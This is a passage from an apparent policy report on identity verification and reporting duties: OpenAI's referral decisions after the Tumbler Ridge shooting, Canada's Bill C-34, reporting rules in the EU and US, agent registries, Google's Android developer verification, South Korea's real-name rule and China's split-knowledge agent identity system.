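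The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026). The provincial government says OpenAI met its officials the day after the shooting, at a meeting arranged earlier, and did not mention the account. The company asked for an RCMP contact a day later.

The ban hadn't kept Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT either. O'Leary says OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it missed her second account. The company found that account only after her name became public, which suggests the account's details could be linked to her. A check that tied accounts to a verified person might therefore have enforced the ban. But it wouldn't have changed the decision not to call the police, and she could have switched to another company's chatbot.

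Nobody can know whether a referral in June would have prevented the shooting. The police would have had to find enough in the conversations to act on, and the effect of any action would have had to last until February. But a referral would have let them combine the conversations with whatever else they knew about her, which OpenAI could not do.

### What OpenAI and Canada changed

Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February and were disappointed that it offered no substantial new safety measures, according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). Two days later O'Leary sent the letter, which promised:

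- a direct contact with Canadian police
- better detection of banned users who open new accounts
- periodic reviews of the thresholds at which the automated system flags violence
- further work on the criteria for referrals.

OpenAI had already loosened those criteria. Its reviewers no longer expect a user to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary says that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today.

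She dates the work with these experts to "several months" before her letter, so at least some of it probably began before the shooting. If OpenAI had applied the looser criteria to accounts it had already banned, it might have reviewed Van Rootselaar's case again. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked for a similar review in March. He wanted the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, according to Osman (2026) in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

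David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the changes "cold comfort", according to The Logic, and wanted federal rules on when AI companies must contact the police. The federal government introduced a weaker measure, Bill C-34, on 10 June. It would make chatbot companies publish their criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and the number of notifications they make. Because of the words "if any", a company could apparently comply by stating that it has no criteria. The maximum administrative penalty would be C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to the law firm Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026).

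The bill is stricter about what the chatbot itself must do. If a user expresses an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the service must interrupt the conversation at once and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. This could help someone in distress without the company reporting them to anyone, though a determined attacker can ignore the advice.

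Geist (2026), a law professor, supports the government's choice. He argues that compulsory reporting would undermine privacy and encourage companies to watch their users, and he notes that a review after five years must consider whether to impose a duty to report. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy adds that reporting is a last resort, and that safer design could prevent some of these situations. British Columbia's attorney general, however, said the bill fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

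Requiring companies to publish their reporting criteria could also encourage them to report users. The Epoch Times opinion piece *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* predicts that companies will treat the requirement as encouragement to hand over private chats that the police would otherwise need a judge's permission to see. This seems plausible, because a company that reported nobody would have to publish that fact.

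Parliament hadn't passed the bill by 19 November, when experts were still urging MPs to do so, according to The Canadian Press' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026).

### The lawsuits

Victims' families filed the first seven lawsuits in California. School staff and students filed 30 more in September (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). British Columbia's government sued on 21 September, claiming that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). By November there were 41 suits.

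OpenAI asked the court on 18 November to dismiss them all. It argues that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California ruling that psychotherapists must protect people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

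That is a good technical answer, but it leaves open whether a company should owe something to the people at risk once its own staff have read threatening conversations. Stacey's comparison is also difficult because California's statute on therapists covers serious threats against a "reasonably identifiable" victim, and O'Leary says that users might not name a target.

On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the chat logs be released on 8 December, except for passages about making weapons. OpenAI had cited the Stored Communications Act, which limits when providers can disclose users' messages. She found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She was ruling on whether to seal court documents, so the wider question of whether the Act covers ChatGPT remains open.

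If the plaintiffs win damages, AI companies will have a strong reason to report more users, much as penalties push banks to file suspicious activity reports defensively. If OpenAI wins, companies will remain largely free to set their own thresholds for reporting, at least in California.

### Three reporting rules

OpenAI's policy is an example of discretionary referral. US law allows this even where the Stored Communications Act applies, because a provider may disclose messages to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure. The European Union and the United States also require referral for some crimes.

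| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Penalty for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary referral, as at OpenAI | The company judges that there is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm | The police | None under the policy, though victims may sue |
| Article 18, Digital Services Act | A hosting company learns of information that raises a suspicion of a past, present or likely crime threatening someone's life or safety | Police or judicial authorities in the EU country concerned, or, if that is unclear, those in the company's home country, Europol or both | Each country sets its own, up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
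| US child protection law (18 U.S.C. § 2258A) | A provider has actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material, or of some related crimes | The CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) | For a knowing and wilful failure, up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that. For providers with under 100 million monthly users, $600,000 and $850,000 |

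Article 18 has a lower threshold than OpenAI used, because a host can suspect that a crime is "likely" without knowing when it would happen. If two reviewers did see a credible threat, a European host in the same position would probably have had to report it. But Article 18 covers companies that store information for users, and lawyers disagree about whether that includes chatbot providers.

The US rule is the clearest about when companies must report. Companies find most known abuse images by comparing each file's digital fingerprint with those of images people have already reviewed. Software can't recognise a threat of violence this way, because a novelist, an angry teenager and a killer could all write the same sentence.

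Neither compulsory rule requires companies to look for crimes. Companies have to report only what they find, so a company that looks less will have less to report.

### Reporting at scale

Even with a clear trigger for reporting, the American system produces more reports than the police can handle. NCMEC received 36.2 million CyberTipline reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, or about 56,000 a day in 2024. Part of the fall came from letting companies combine reports about the same viral image, and NCMEC counts 29.2 million separate incidents in 2024.

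Grossman, Pfefferkorn, Thiel and colleagues (2024) at Stanford interviewed 66 people, including police officers and platform employees, for *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*. Officers said they struggle to decide which reports to investigate first, because two reports can look almost identical when only one leads to a child who is being abused. Many reports lack basic information about the user or the circumstances. Some concern an old image that people are sharing as a joke or out of outrage, but the platform hasn't ticked the box for such cases.

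Better forms would help, and so would more engineers at NCMEC, which has trouble competing with technology companies for staff. More reports of the same quality would probably make things worse, because officers have to spend time on each one before they can tell whether it matters.

A mistaken report can also do lasting damage. Hill (2022) describes one in the New York Times article *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor*. In February 2021, a San Francisco father photographed his son's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied the photos to Google's servers, where software flagged them. Google disabled his account and reported him.

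Mark lost his email, his family photos and his phone number, since Google was also his phone company. The police obtained a warrant for his Google data and concluded that he had committed no crime. The investigator had tried to contact him, but his phone number and email address no longer worked. Google still refused to restore the account after the police cleared him.

The police could see the context, including the messages about the doctor, and rightly closed the case. Google caused the lasting damage by treating its own suspicion as final.

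### When a provider becomes an agent of the state

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies, so Google can choose to scan its users' files without a warrant. If Congress ordered it to scan them, a court could treat Google as a government agent and the scan as a warrantless search of millions of people. Defendants could then ask judges to exclude the evidence. This is one reason the law requires providers to report abuse material they know about but expressly doesn't require them to look for it.

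Strong government encouragement may be enough to cause the same problem. In *Skinner* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches, even where federal rules authorised the tests without requiring them. It upheld the tests as reasonable, but a scan of everyone's private messages would be harder to defend.

The problem also affects what happens after a report. In *Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email, and an NCMEC analyst then opened the email and all four images. A federal appeals court held that NCMEC was a government body or agent and had searched further than AOL. In *Wilson* (2021), another appeals court held that the police needed a warrant to open files that Google's software had matched but no Google employee had viewed. Other appeals courts have disagreed about such matches.

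If nobody at the company has looked at a file, the police may need a warrant to find out whether the report is worth pursuing. The company's staff could avoid this by looking first, but if the government directs them to, it risks making the company an agent of the government.

A US law requiring AI companies to scan conversations for threats would run into this difficulty. A law requiring them only to report threats their staff had already found would be safer, though it might tempt companies to stop looking for them.

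The difficulty is much smaller for an agent registry. Most entries are public, so the police don't need a warrant to read them. Courts have also generally given business records, such as a customer's sign-up details, less protection than private messages. A duty to screen public entries would probably survive a challenge that would defeat a duty to scan email.

### What a registry could report

A registry operator has much less evidence than OpenAI had, because it doesn't see what agents say to each other. Occasionally an entry is incriminating by itself, such as one for an agent that offers stolen card numbers, but usually the operator has to rely on complaints.

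In the invoice case, the payer could send the operator the false invoice and the number of the bank account that was paid. The operator could add the registrant's email address, the IP addresses used to sign in, the registration date and any other agents on the account. That might help the police find the fraudster, but the payer knows more about the crime and can report it directly, starting with the bank.

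None of the three rules would require the operator to report this fraud, because it doesn't threaten anyone's life or safety or involve child abuse. Article 18 could apply to other cases, such as a credible complaint that someone is using an agent to find and kill a former partner. The article has no exemption for small companies, so even an operator in the EU with two employees would need to know which authority to notify. Canada's bill probably wouldn't cover registries, because its category for other online services excludes those whose main purpose is to provide directories or search results.

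An operator can still usefully report a fraud when it sees a pattern that no victim can. If five businesses complain about five different agents and all five belong to one account, only the operator knows that the cases are connected. Forwarding every complaint would be a mistake, because if most were out of scope, as most complaints to ICANN are, the registry would add to the problem that Grossman and colleagues describe.

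Warning other registries would be faster and would deal with displacement, since the fraudster may already be registering elsewhere, but one operator's mistake could spread to the others. A warning should therefore include the domain, the agent's key and the evidence, so that each recipient can make its own decision, and it should expire unless someone renews it. Sharing the registrant's legal name would make the warning harder to evade, but it would also create a blacklist of people, with the legal risks that involves.

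Publishing a revocation informs the businesses about to deal with the agent, which most need to know, and requires no personal information. Certificate authorities already publish revocations with a short reason code, such as one for a stolen key, and a registry could do the same with a code for impersonation. The registrant can see the notice and appeal, unlike a person named in a confidential police report. Revocation works only if businesses check for it, and it doesn't stop the fraudster from returning under another name.

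For the false invoice, an operator with good evidence should probably revoke the entry first, then warn other registries about the domain, and leave the payer to contact the bank and the police. If someone's life is threatened, the operator should contact the police before revoking the entry, because revoking it would alert the suspect and do little to protect the victim. In either case, the operator should save its records before it acts and keep a way of contacting the registrant that doesn't depend on the account it is closing.

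## Google's identity checks on Android developers

Google wants to identify the people who write Android apps, mainly so that those it bans can't easily come back under another name. Android has long allowed sideloading, which means installing apps from any source outside an official store. In *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, Frey (2025) announced that Google would require every app on a certified Android device to come from a developer whose identity it had verified. The rule was to start in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026.

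Certified devices are those that ship with Google's services. *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that F-Droid, a non-profit catalogue of free and open-source apps, puts them at more than 95% of Android devices outside China. Google can change the rules for almost everyone who writes Android apps, whereas customers of a registrar or cloud provider can switch to another if it tightens its rules.

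### What a developer has to provide

A developer who wants to distribute an app widely outside Google's app store, Google Play, first opens an account and pays $25, according to Slashdot's *Google Will Launch Android App Verification Requirement Globally In January 2027* (2026). The developer gives Google a legal name and address, plus a phone number and email address that Google verifies. Under Google's *Android Developer Verification*, individuals may also have to send a government photo ID and proof of address. Organisations must send their registration documents and a representative's photo ID, and they generally need a D-U-N-S number, a code that the firm Dun & Bradstreet assigns to businesses.

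The developer then registers each app. Every Android app has a package name, such as org.example.calendar, and its developer signs it with a private key so that phones can recognise genuine updates. To prove ownership, the developer sends Google a copy of the app signed with that key, but not the key itself. Google says registering an app takes less than ten minutes.

This resembles the domain check in ANS, except that Google also finds out who the applicant is.

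Most developers on Google Play didn't have to do much. Google has verified them since 2023, and it registered over 99% of their apps automatically. Everyone else has three options:

| Route | What the developer provides | Reach | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full account | Verified identity and a fee | Any store or website | Nothing new |
| Limited distribution account | No government ID and no fee | 50 devices | Authorise the device |
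| No registration | Nothing | Any channel except stores that require verification | Use a developer tool or complete the "advanced flow" |

Google designed the limited account for students, teachers and hobbyists. According to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026), Google launched these accounts in August 2026 with a cap of 20 devices and later raised it to 50. Fifty devices is plenty for a class project but far too few for a volunteer whose free app has 5,000 users. It could also be enough for a fraudster who targets a few wealthy victims and can persuade them to authorise their phones.

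### The 24-hour wait

The original announcement didn't mention a way to install unregistered apps, and in September 2025 Google was warning that phones would block them. It has since added two routes. One is Android Debug Bridge, a tool that developers use to control a phone from a computer. The other is the advanced flow, which Simons (2026), in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, describes step by step:

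1. The user opens the phone's developer options and finds the setting for apps from unverified developers.
2. They switch it on.
3. They unlock the phone again and confirm that nobody is pressuring them.
4. They restart the phone.
5. They wait 24 hours.
6. They return to the setting and allow unverified apps for seven days or indefinitely.

This procedure targets scams in which a caller claims to be from the victim's bank and talks them through installing a fake app. Restarting the phone ends the call, and the wait gives the victim a day to ring the real bank. The procedure should help victims regardless of who wrote the app, and it doesn't require the developer to identify themselves.

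The delay will also make the effect of the identity checks harder to measure. If fraud falls once both are in force, the delay may account for most of the drop. Researchers had the same problem with China's .cn domain, where the paperwork requirement and a higher price took effect together.

The setting applies to all unverified developers, so someone who turns it on indefinitely to install one trusted calendar app will find it easier to install a scammer's app later, though Google's malware scanner, Play Protect, still runs.

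### Ninety times more malware

Google's main evidence is a comparison of malware from its store and from other sources. In August 2025, Frey reported over 50 times more malware from "internet-sideloaded sources" than on Google Play. By March 2026, the figure was over 90 times, according to *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026).

Sideloading is plausibly riskier on average, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference identity checks would remove, partly because Google also reviews the apps in its store. Frey compares the new rule to an ID check at an airport, which is separate from the screening of bags. In those terms, Google has compared passengers who had both checks with passengers who may have had neither, and now proposes to give the second group only the ID check.

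The ratio also doesn't show the absolute risk. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 installs from Google Play is malware (an invented figure). At 90 times that rate, about 1 in 1,100 sideloaded installs would be malware. If the Google Play rate were ten times higher, the sideloading rate would be too, and the case for doing something would be much stronger. Frey doesn't explain whether Google counted apps, installs or infected phones.

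The rise from 50 to 90 doesn't have to mean that sideloading got worse either, because a 44% fall in malware on Google Play would have produced it with no change in the amount of sideloaded malware.

An average for all sideloading also combines very different sources. Sideloading includes installing an app from a link in a stranger's text message and installing one from F-Droid, whose staff and volunteers inspect an app's source code before distributing the app.

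It would be more useful to compare malware on Google Play before and after 2023, when Google began verifying developers there. Frey says the company has "seen firsthand" how much verification helped but gives no numbers. Even if the numbers showed a drop in malware, it might be partly due to better scanning over the same period.

### Slowing down repeat offenders

Google's argument doesn't depend entirely on the malware ratio, because Frey also claims that verification will make it much harder for someone to release another harmful app soon after Google removes the first. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Malware* (July 2026), F-Droid concedes that the rule may slow down known offenders, who would have to create or buy another account. But it considers this a narrow problem and notes that the rule does nothing to stop anyone's first malicious app.

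The problem may not be so narrow, since a few accounts published most of the malware on ClawHub. But those accounts were publishing in bulk, which isn't the same as returning after a ban. It's unclear how much a new identity costs an attacker. If a straw registrant charges $200 (another invented figure), each new account costs $225 with the $25 fee, and an attacker whose app steals $300 from a single victim before Google bans it has made a profit. As with bulletproof hosting, the extra cost would matter more to people who make only a few cents from each install.

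F-Droid would prefer Google to scan apps more closely if they ask for powerful permissions or come from suspicious sources. This would target the malware directly and leave most volunteers alone, although it would miss scams that look like ordinary apps. F-Droid also suggests letting users choose among several organisations that certify developers, much as relying parties under ANS could choose among rating services. Users would then have an alternative to Google, but a scammer on the phone could tell the victim which certifier to choose.

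### Why F-Droid can't register its apps

F-Droid has no user accounts and doesn't know how many users it has. When a developer publishes an app's source code, F-Droid's team checks that the app is fully open source and looks for undisclosed advertising and trackers. F-Droid then builds the app itself. It normally signs the result with its own key, but it can distribute the app signed with the developer's key if anyone can rebuild exactly the same file from the source.

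In September 2025 F-Droid warned that Google's rule would end the project in its present form. F-Droid can't require thousands of volunteers to register with Google. It also refuses to register the apps itself, because whoever registers a package name controls who may distribute an app under it. F-Droid would in effect be taking the apps away from their developers.

Google has since published a guide to registering apps on open-source registries. It is also introducing software that lets an app store register apps on a developer's behalf, according to Google's *Android developer verification* (2026). This reduces the paperwork, but the developer presumably still has to open an account and authorise the store. A developer who has died or lost interest in an app won't do that, even if other people still use it.

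Volunteers also have little reason to complete the process. A company can treat the $25 fee and passport scan as a minor part of doing business, but someone who gives an app away gets nothing in return. The ten minutes it takes probably deter volunteers less than having to send identity documents to Google or accept its terms.

Google's *Let's talk security* points out that developers can still write apps in its programming tools without verification, and they can now distribute them through the advanced flow as well. Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rule, therefore overstates the rule's effect when it says that nobody will be able to develop Android apps without registering. Its case is stronger on sharing an app with a wider community, because a developer who won't register has to persuade every new user to spend a day turning off a security feature.

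### Anonymous developers and hostile governments

Some developers need to stay anonymous for their safety. Someone in an authoritarian country, for example, might publish an app for getting around censorship under a pseudonym. To reach more than 50 phones in the ordinary way, they would now have to give Google their legal name and address. Even if Google kept these confidential, a government with authority over it could force it to hand them over, and a thief who broke into the records could expose the developer.

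The advanced flow still lets this person distribute an app, but their users would have to wait 24 hours to install it. If the government blocks a messaging service on the morning of a protest, the app would arrive too late. Users could change the setting in advance, but most people don't prepare for such things.

A government that knows who developed an app can also threaten that person without acting against the app itself. The developer may then withdraw the app, apparently by choice, which would be very hard to detect in any count of apps that Google blocked.

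In June 2026, Google began installing a new system service on most Android devices to check whether apps are registered. F-Droid also asks what the service reports to Google about the apps people install. A list of someone's apps can reveal their religion or an illness, so a scheme for identifying developers may also collect sensitive information about the people who use their apps.

### Who decides what counts as malware

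Frey says Google will confirm who developers are without reviewing the content of their apps. But to shut out a repeat offender, Google must decide that an earlier app was harmful, which is a judgement about content. The terms for the new accounts let Google close a developer's account for distributing "malware or other harmful applications", and F-Droid complains that the terms don't define malware.

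F-Droid gives the example of ad blockers, which it says Google has long banned from its store and in some cases classified as malware. Google earns much of its money from advertising, so it has an interest in how ad blockers are classified. A government could also press Google to treat an app it disliked as malware. F-Droid also has an interest, since it runs a competing catalogue, but a published definition of malware and an independent appeal would address much of its complaint with little loss of security.

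Google's size makes these disputes more serious, but it could also make the checks effective. When China tightened the rules for .cn, spammers moved to .ru within weeks. A malware author can't easily move to another version of Android that victims already use. An honest developer whom Google wrongly bans has the same problem, and may be left with only the advanced flow.

More competition among app stores wouldn't solve this. *Challengers Approach* (Liu and Gedlu, 2026) reports that Google has begun allowing rival app stores in Google Play. Those stores can compete on price and selection, but once the rule covers every source of apps, developers who use them will still need to register with Google for users to install their apps normally.

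An agent registry could gain similar power if most relying parties refused agents that it didn't list. ANS reduces this risk by allowing many operators, and AIRS reduces it by giving its central registry no power to revoke identities. The Android case comes closest to a registry that is both hard to avoid and free to expel people. An operator in that position would need much stronger rules on appeals than the MCP Registry has.

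### Since 30 September

Google's 2025 plan for the first phase covered any app installed on a certified device in the four countries. By June 2026, before the phase began, Google had limited it to installs from seven stores: Google Play and those run by Honor, Oppo, Samsung, Transsion, Vivo and Xiaomi. Google Play already verified its developers, so the main change was at the other six stores.

The rule took effect on 30 September, Keverenge (2026) reported the next day in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*. Its effect on sideloading in those countries is less clear. Google's programme page describes protections for people who install from participating stores, but Google's *Register for limited distribution on Android devices* warns that no unregistered app will be installable in those countries. Keverenge reported that users could still sideload such apps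 through the advanced flow.

On 19 November Google announced that it would start extending the rule to all countries in January 2027, beginning with the same seven stores. Over several months the rule will expand to cover every source, including sideloading and open-source registries. Google says developers have registered millions of apps since March, and that these apps account for over 99% of Android installs.

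That figure is weak evidence about volunteers because it counts installs, and popular apps account for most of those. Suppose people install 100 billion Android apps a year. Ten thousand volunteer apps with 1,000 installs each would make up 0.01% of the total, so all of them could disappear and Google could still report over 99%. F-Droid also objects to treating registration as a sign of support, since Google automatically enrolled most apps on its store.

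Google's November figures don't cover malware in the four countries or the number of apps that developers have withdrawn. F-Droid is still operating, and days before the deadline it announced its biggest update in ten years (Mehta, 2026, *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown*). This doesn't disprove F-Droid's warning, because the rule doesn't yet fully apply to open-source registries.

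Governments have mostly supported Google. Frey's announcement quoted praise from ministries in Indonesia and Thailand and from Brazil's banking federation. More than 70 organisations, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union and Norway's consumer council, signed an open letter against the rule, but F-Droid admitted in July that legislators and regulators had been "unreceptive". Banks and ministries hear from fraud victims every day but are less likely to hear from people who decided not to publish an app because of the rule.

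### How Google could test the rule

Because Google is starting in four countries, it can compare them with others to measure the rule's effect. Suppose infections per 100,000 phones fell from 200 to 120 in those countries, and from 150 to 120 in similar countries without the rule. The drop was 80 in the first group and 30 in the second, so the rule might account for the difference of 50.

This would be an imperfect experiment because Google chose countries where fake-app scams were a particular problem, and a temporary rise in scams there could have ended without the rule. The first phase also focused mainly on app stores, while Google's malware figures are about sideloading. A better test would be to extend the rule to sideloading in some countries several months before others, which the gradual global rollout may allow.

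Google should have much of the necessary data, since Play Protect scans certified devices for malware. It could also estimate the harm to honest developers by counting the harmless apps that lost most of their new users after the rule took effect. It couldn't count the apps that people never released because they didn't want to give Google their names, so a survey of volunteer developers would have to cover those.

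## Real-name registration by law in South Korea and China

Google can identify most Android developers because it controls the platform, while a government can legally require identity checks across a whole class of services. South Korea did this for website comments in 2007, and its Constitutional Court struck the rule down five years later. In China, government bodies and a technology company have designed a system that ties AI agents to real people while hiding those people's names from businesses.

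### South Korea's rule for commenters

From July 2007, large South Korean websites had to verify users' identities before letting them post. The government was responding to anger about online abuse, which many people blamed for several suicides. At first the rule covered portals with more than 300,000 visitors a day and news sites with more than 200,000. In 2009 the government lowered both thresholds to 100,000.

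Users typically entered their name and resident registration number, which the state assigns to every citizen, and the site checked that the two matched. They could still comment under a nickname. The site had to keep the identity data while the comment was online and for six months afterwards, so that investigators could find the author.

According to the Korea Communications Commission, malicious comments fell from 13.9% of the total in 2007 to 13.0% a year later, a drop of 0.9 percentage points in return for identifying everybody who commented. *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho, Kim and Acquisti, 2012) found that swearing and similar behaviour fell by as much as 30% overall. But people who had commented only once or twice changed the most, while the heaviest commenters hardly changed. If registrants behave the same way, a name check would mainly affect occasional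 users, who probably don't cause most of the trouble.

In April 2009 Google turned off YouTube uploads and comments for anyone whose country setting was South Korea, to avoid having to verify them under the rule. Users could get both back by choosing another country.

In July 2011 attackers stole the details of about 35 million users from SK Communications, which ran the Nate portal and the Cyworld social network, in a country of about 50 million people. The stolen data included names, phone numbers and encrypted resident registration numbers, which are much harder to change than a password. The real-name rule contributed by giving sites a legal reason to keep identity data they would have been safer without, but it wasn't the only cause, because many Korean sites had collected these numbers before 2007.

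On 23 August 2012 the Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down for violating freedom of expression and people's control over their personal data. The judges accepted its aim but thought less intrusive measures could achieve it. Police could trace offenders by their internet addresses, and victims could have a comment removed or sue for damages. Illegal posts hadn't clearly declined, while users had moved to foreign sites. People without a resident registration number, such as foreigners, had difficulty posting. The court also worried about leaks of the stored data. A separate real-name rule for election periods lasted until 2021.

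The ruling applies only partly to agent registries. Many agents buy things or send invoices, and courts generally allow more regulation of commerce than of political comment. The argument about stored data applies more directly, since a registry that keeps passport scans would also attract hackers.

### How the Chinese system ties an agent to a person

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* describes a design in which a business that deals with an agent never receives the identity of the agent's owner. The paper's writers call the method split-knowledge binding, because two government bodies each hold half of the information that links an agent to a person. They work for organisations that build or run the system, and one founded a company that holds shares in the operator.

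China's police ministry (公安部) runs an online identity service. The ministry's rules for the service, *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), let people get a code of letters and digits that stands for their identity without showing it. TechNode's *China rolls out national online ID card platform* (2025) reports that the service launched nationally in July 2025, when people had already downloaded its app over 16 million times.

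The State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under China's economic planning agency, holds the other half. An individual registers an agent as follows:

1. The person opens SIC's application, which sends them to the police ministry's service.
2. The ministry verifies who they are, partly with a live face check. It sends SIC a confirmation and a reference number, but no name. The number is always the same for this person at SIC and would be different at any other organisation.
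3. SIC gives the person a digital identifier.
4. The person installs SIC's connector software next to the agent. The agent has its own pair of keys, and SIC signs a credential linking the person's digital identifier to the agent's public key.
5. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which also runs the .cn domain and its real-name rules, issues the agent an address in the form agent-name@registry-suffix.
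6. When a business asks for proof, the agent uses the credential to produce a new one. The business can verify that a real person stands behind the agent, and it keeps a record of the proof.

The person does the first three steps only once. For each further agent, they register a new key and get a new credential.

| Party | What it holds | What it doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Police ministry | The reference number and the person's identity | Which agents the person has |
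| SIC | The reference number, the digital identifier, and the agent's key and address | Who the person is |
| CNNIC | The agent's address, location and public key | The reference number or the person |
| Business | The agent's address, the proof and what the agent did there | The reference number or the person |

This avoids the weakness South Korea's rule created. A hacker who broke into a business would find records of agents but no verified names, and a breach at either government body would expose only half of each link.

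It wouldn't stop the $50,000 invoice fraud, though. As with the A-corp proposal, the look-alike supplier's agent could present a valid credential, and this credential is designed to leave out the owner's identity.

### Tracing and revocation

After the fraud, the payer would give the police its record of the agent's proof. A legal authority would then order SIC to hand over the reference number for that agent, and order the police ministry to turn the number into a name. Only the legal authority would be able to connect the name to the agent, because SIC wouldn't learn the name and the ministry wouldn't learn which agent was involved.

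The payer can't start this process without the authorities. That may be acceptable for a $50,000 fraud, but the police might not bother with a $50 one, and then the victim would have nobody to sue. The builders accept this drawback because a procedure that let victims unmask people would also help businesses that want to find out who owns the agents they deal with.

They argue that only tracing gives a victim a legal remedy, because monitoring an agent, rating it or limiting what it can do doesn't identify anyone to sue. This is true once the harm has happened. But a spending cap that blocks the invoice is better for the payer than a lawsuit, and the builders agree that the methods complement each other.

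But their design makes some of those other methods harder. If a marketplace bans an agent, its owner can link another, and the marketplace can't tell that both agents belong to the same person. Ratings don't carry over to the new agent either.

SIC can instead block the person's reference number, which would cut off all their agents without revealing who they are. Businesses that demand a new proof each time would reject the agents the next time they made a request. SIC could technically do this alone, but procedure requires a formal request from an authorised government agency. The builders haven't decided which agencies qualify, whether a block cancels existing credentials or only prevents new ones, or how someone could appeal. Even the MCP Registry, which volunteers moderate, publishes its grounds for removal and offers a way to appeal.

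### Voluntary use and an uncertain launch

No Chinese law currently requires people to register their agents in this system. But businesses can turn away agents without the credential, and if enough businesses do, registration could become hard to avoid. According to Lemos (2025), *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns*, the police ministry's service is also voluntary, though critics fear it increases government control.

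The builders planned a public launch in the third quarter of 2026, and it's unclear whether that happened. Other Chinese agent identity projects did appear around then:

- On 18 September a state research academy, CAICT, began a trial in Xiamen of a network that registers and verifies agents. It had already started one in Beijing, according to 厦门日报's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026).
- By 9 October CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud had launched a platform that relies on domain names, two certificates and a public log, as IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) reported. This is very similar to ANS.
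- On 4 November organisers at a conference in Wuzhen released a platform for registering and looking up agent identities. 科技日报's *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过* (2026) doesn't name its operator.

The Wuzhen platform might be the one in the July paper, but the report mentions neither SIC nor the police ministry.

The system's builders also don't explain whether CNNIC's addresses will serve as the identity codes that China's new technical standards provide for each agent. The market regulator released seven standards on how agents connect to each other on 26 June, according to *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026). The standards are guidance, not law. *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (蔡, 2026) says that more than 2,000 agents in key industries have received the first codes. An agent could presumably have a code without anyone verifying its owner through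 the police ministry.

The industry ministry's Notice 42, issued on 6 November, makes some checks compulsory for phones, tablets and wearables that come with an agent installed. Manufacturers must have these agents tested, including for fraud risks, before the device can get its network licence. The headline of Winzheng's *MIIT Notice No. 42* (2026) says that every such device must carry an identity code, but the article says only that the agents "should" have one, with reference to the standards. The code would help regulators find the agent's maker and version, which is different from identifying the phone's user. 极客网's *从智能体终端管控新规看* (2026) adds that the notice doesn't directly apply to models that companies run on their own networks.

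China may adopt a mandatory security standard for agents offered to the public. Its national standards body approved work on the standard in July. 人民邮电报's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026) lists leaks, loss of control over permissions and misuse of tools among the concerns behind the standard, but doesn't mention tying agents to verified people.

### What the separation can't prevent

SIC and the police ministry report to different parts of the government, but both belong to the same state. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* acknowledges that a state able to compel both can identify anyone in the system. The two bodies are supposed to answer only valid legal orders, but this restraint depends on law and procedure, and no technical barrier stops them from answering an improper request.

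Abuse would also be hard to discover. Each body can log its own half of a trace, but nobody can currently combine the logs, because whoever did so would learn what the system is meant to hide. The system does not notify the person traced. The builders suggest an independent oversight body, published statistics and regular reviews of who may order a trace, but the system includes none of these.

The separation is still useful against a dishonest employee or a thief who gets into one of the two databases. It also requires officials to make two requests, which leaves two sets of records. But if both databases leaked, anyone could use the reference numbers to match them and identify the owner of every agent.

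The builders conclude that such a system is defensible only where courts or other institutions credibly constrain the authority that does the tracing. They decline to say whether China meets this condition because they consider it a legal question outside their expertise. But that question matters most, because South Korea's rule ended through a court's power to overrule the legislature, and Chinese courts can't strike down national laws.

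They promise to publish the number of traces after launch if the government permits it. They acknowledge that a low number would be hard to interpret. It could mean that the system deters misuse, that hardly anyone uses it, or that it is too new to have attracted serious offenders.

### Straw registrants

A fraudster can pay or threaten someone else to pass the face check. Even a trace that works as designed would then lead the police to that person instead of the fraudster. The builders expect this because real-name systems elsewhere have created markets in verified accounts.

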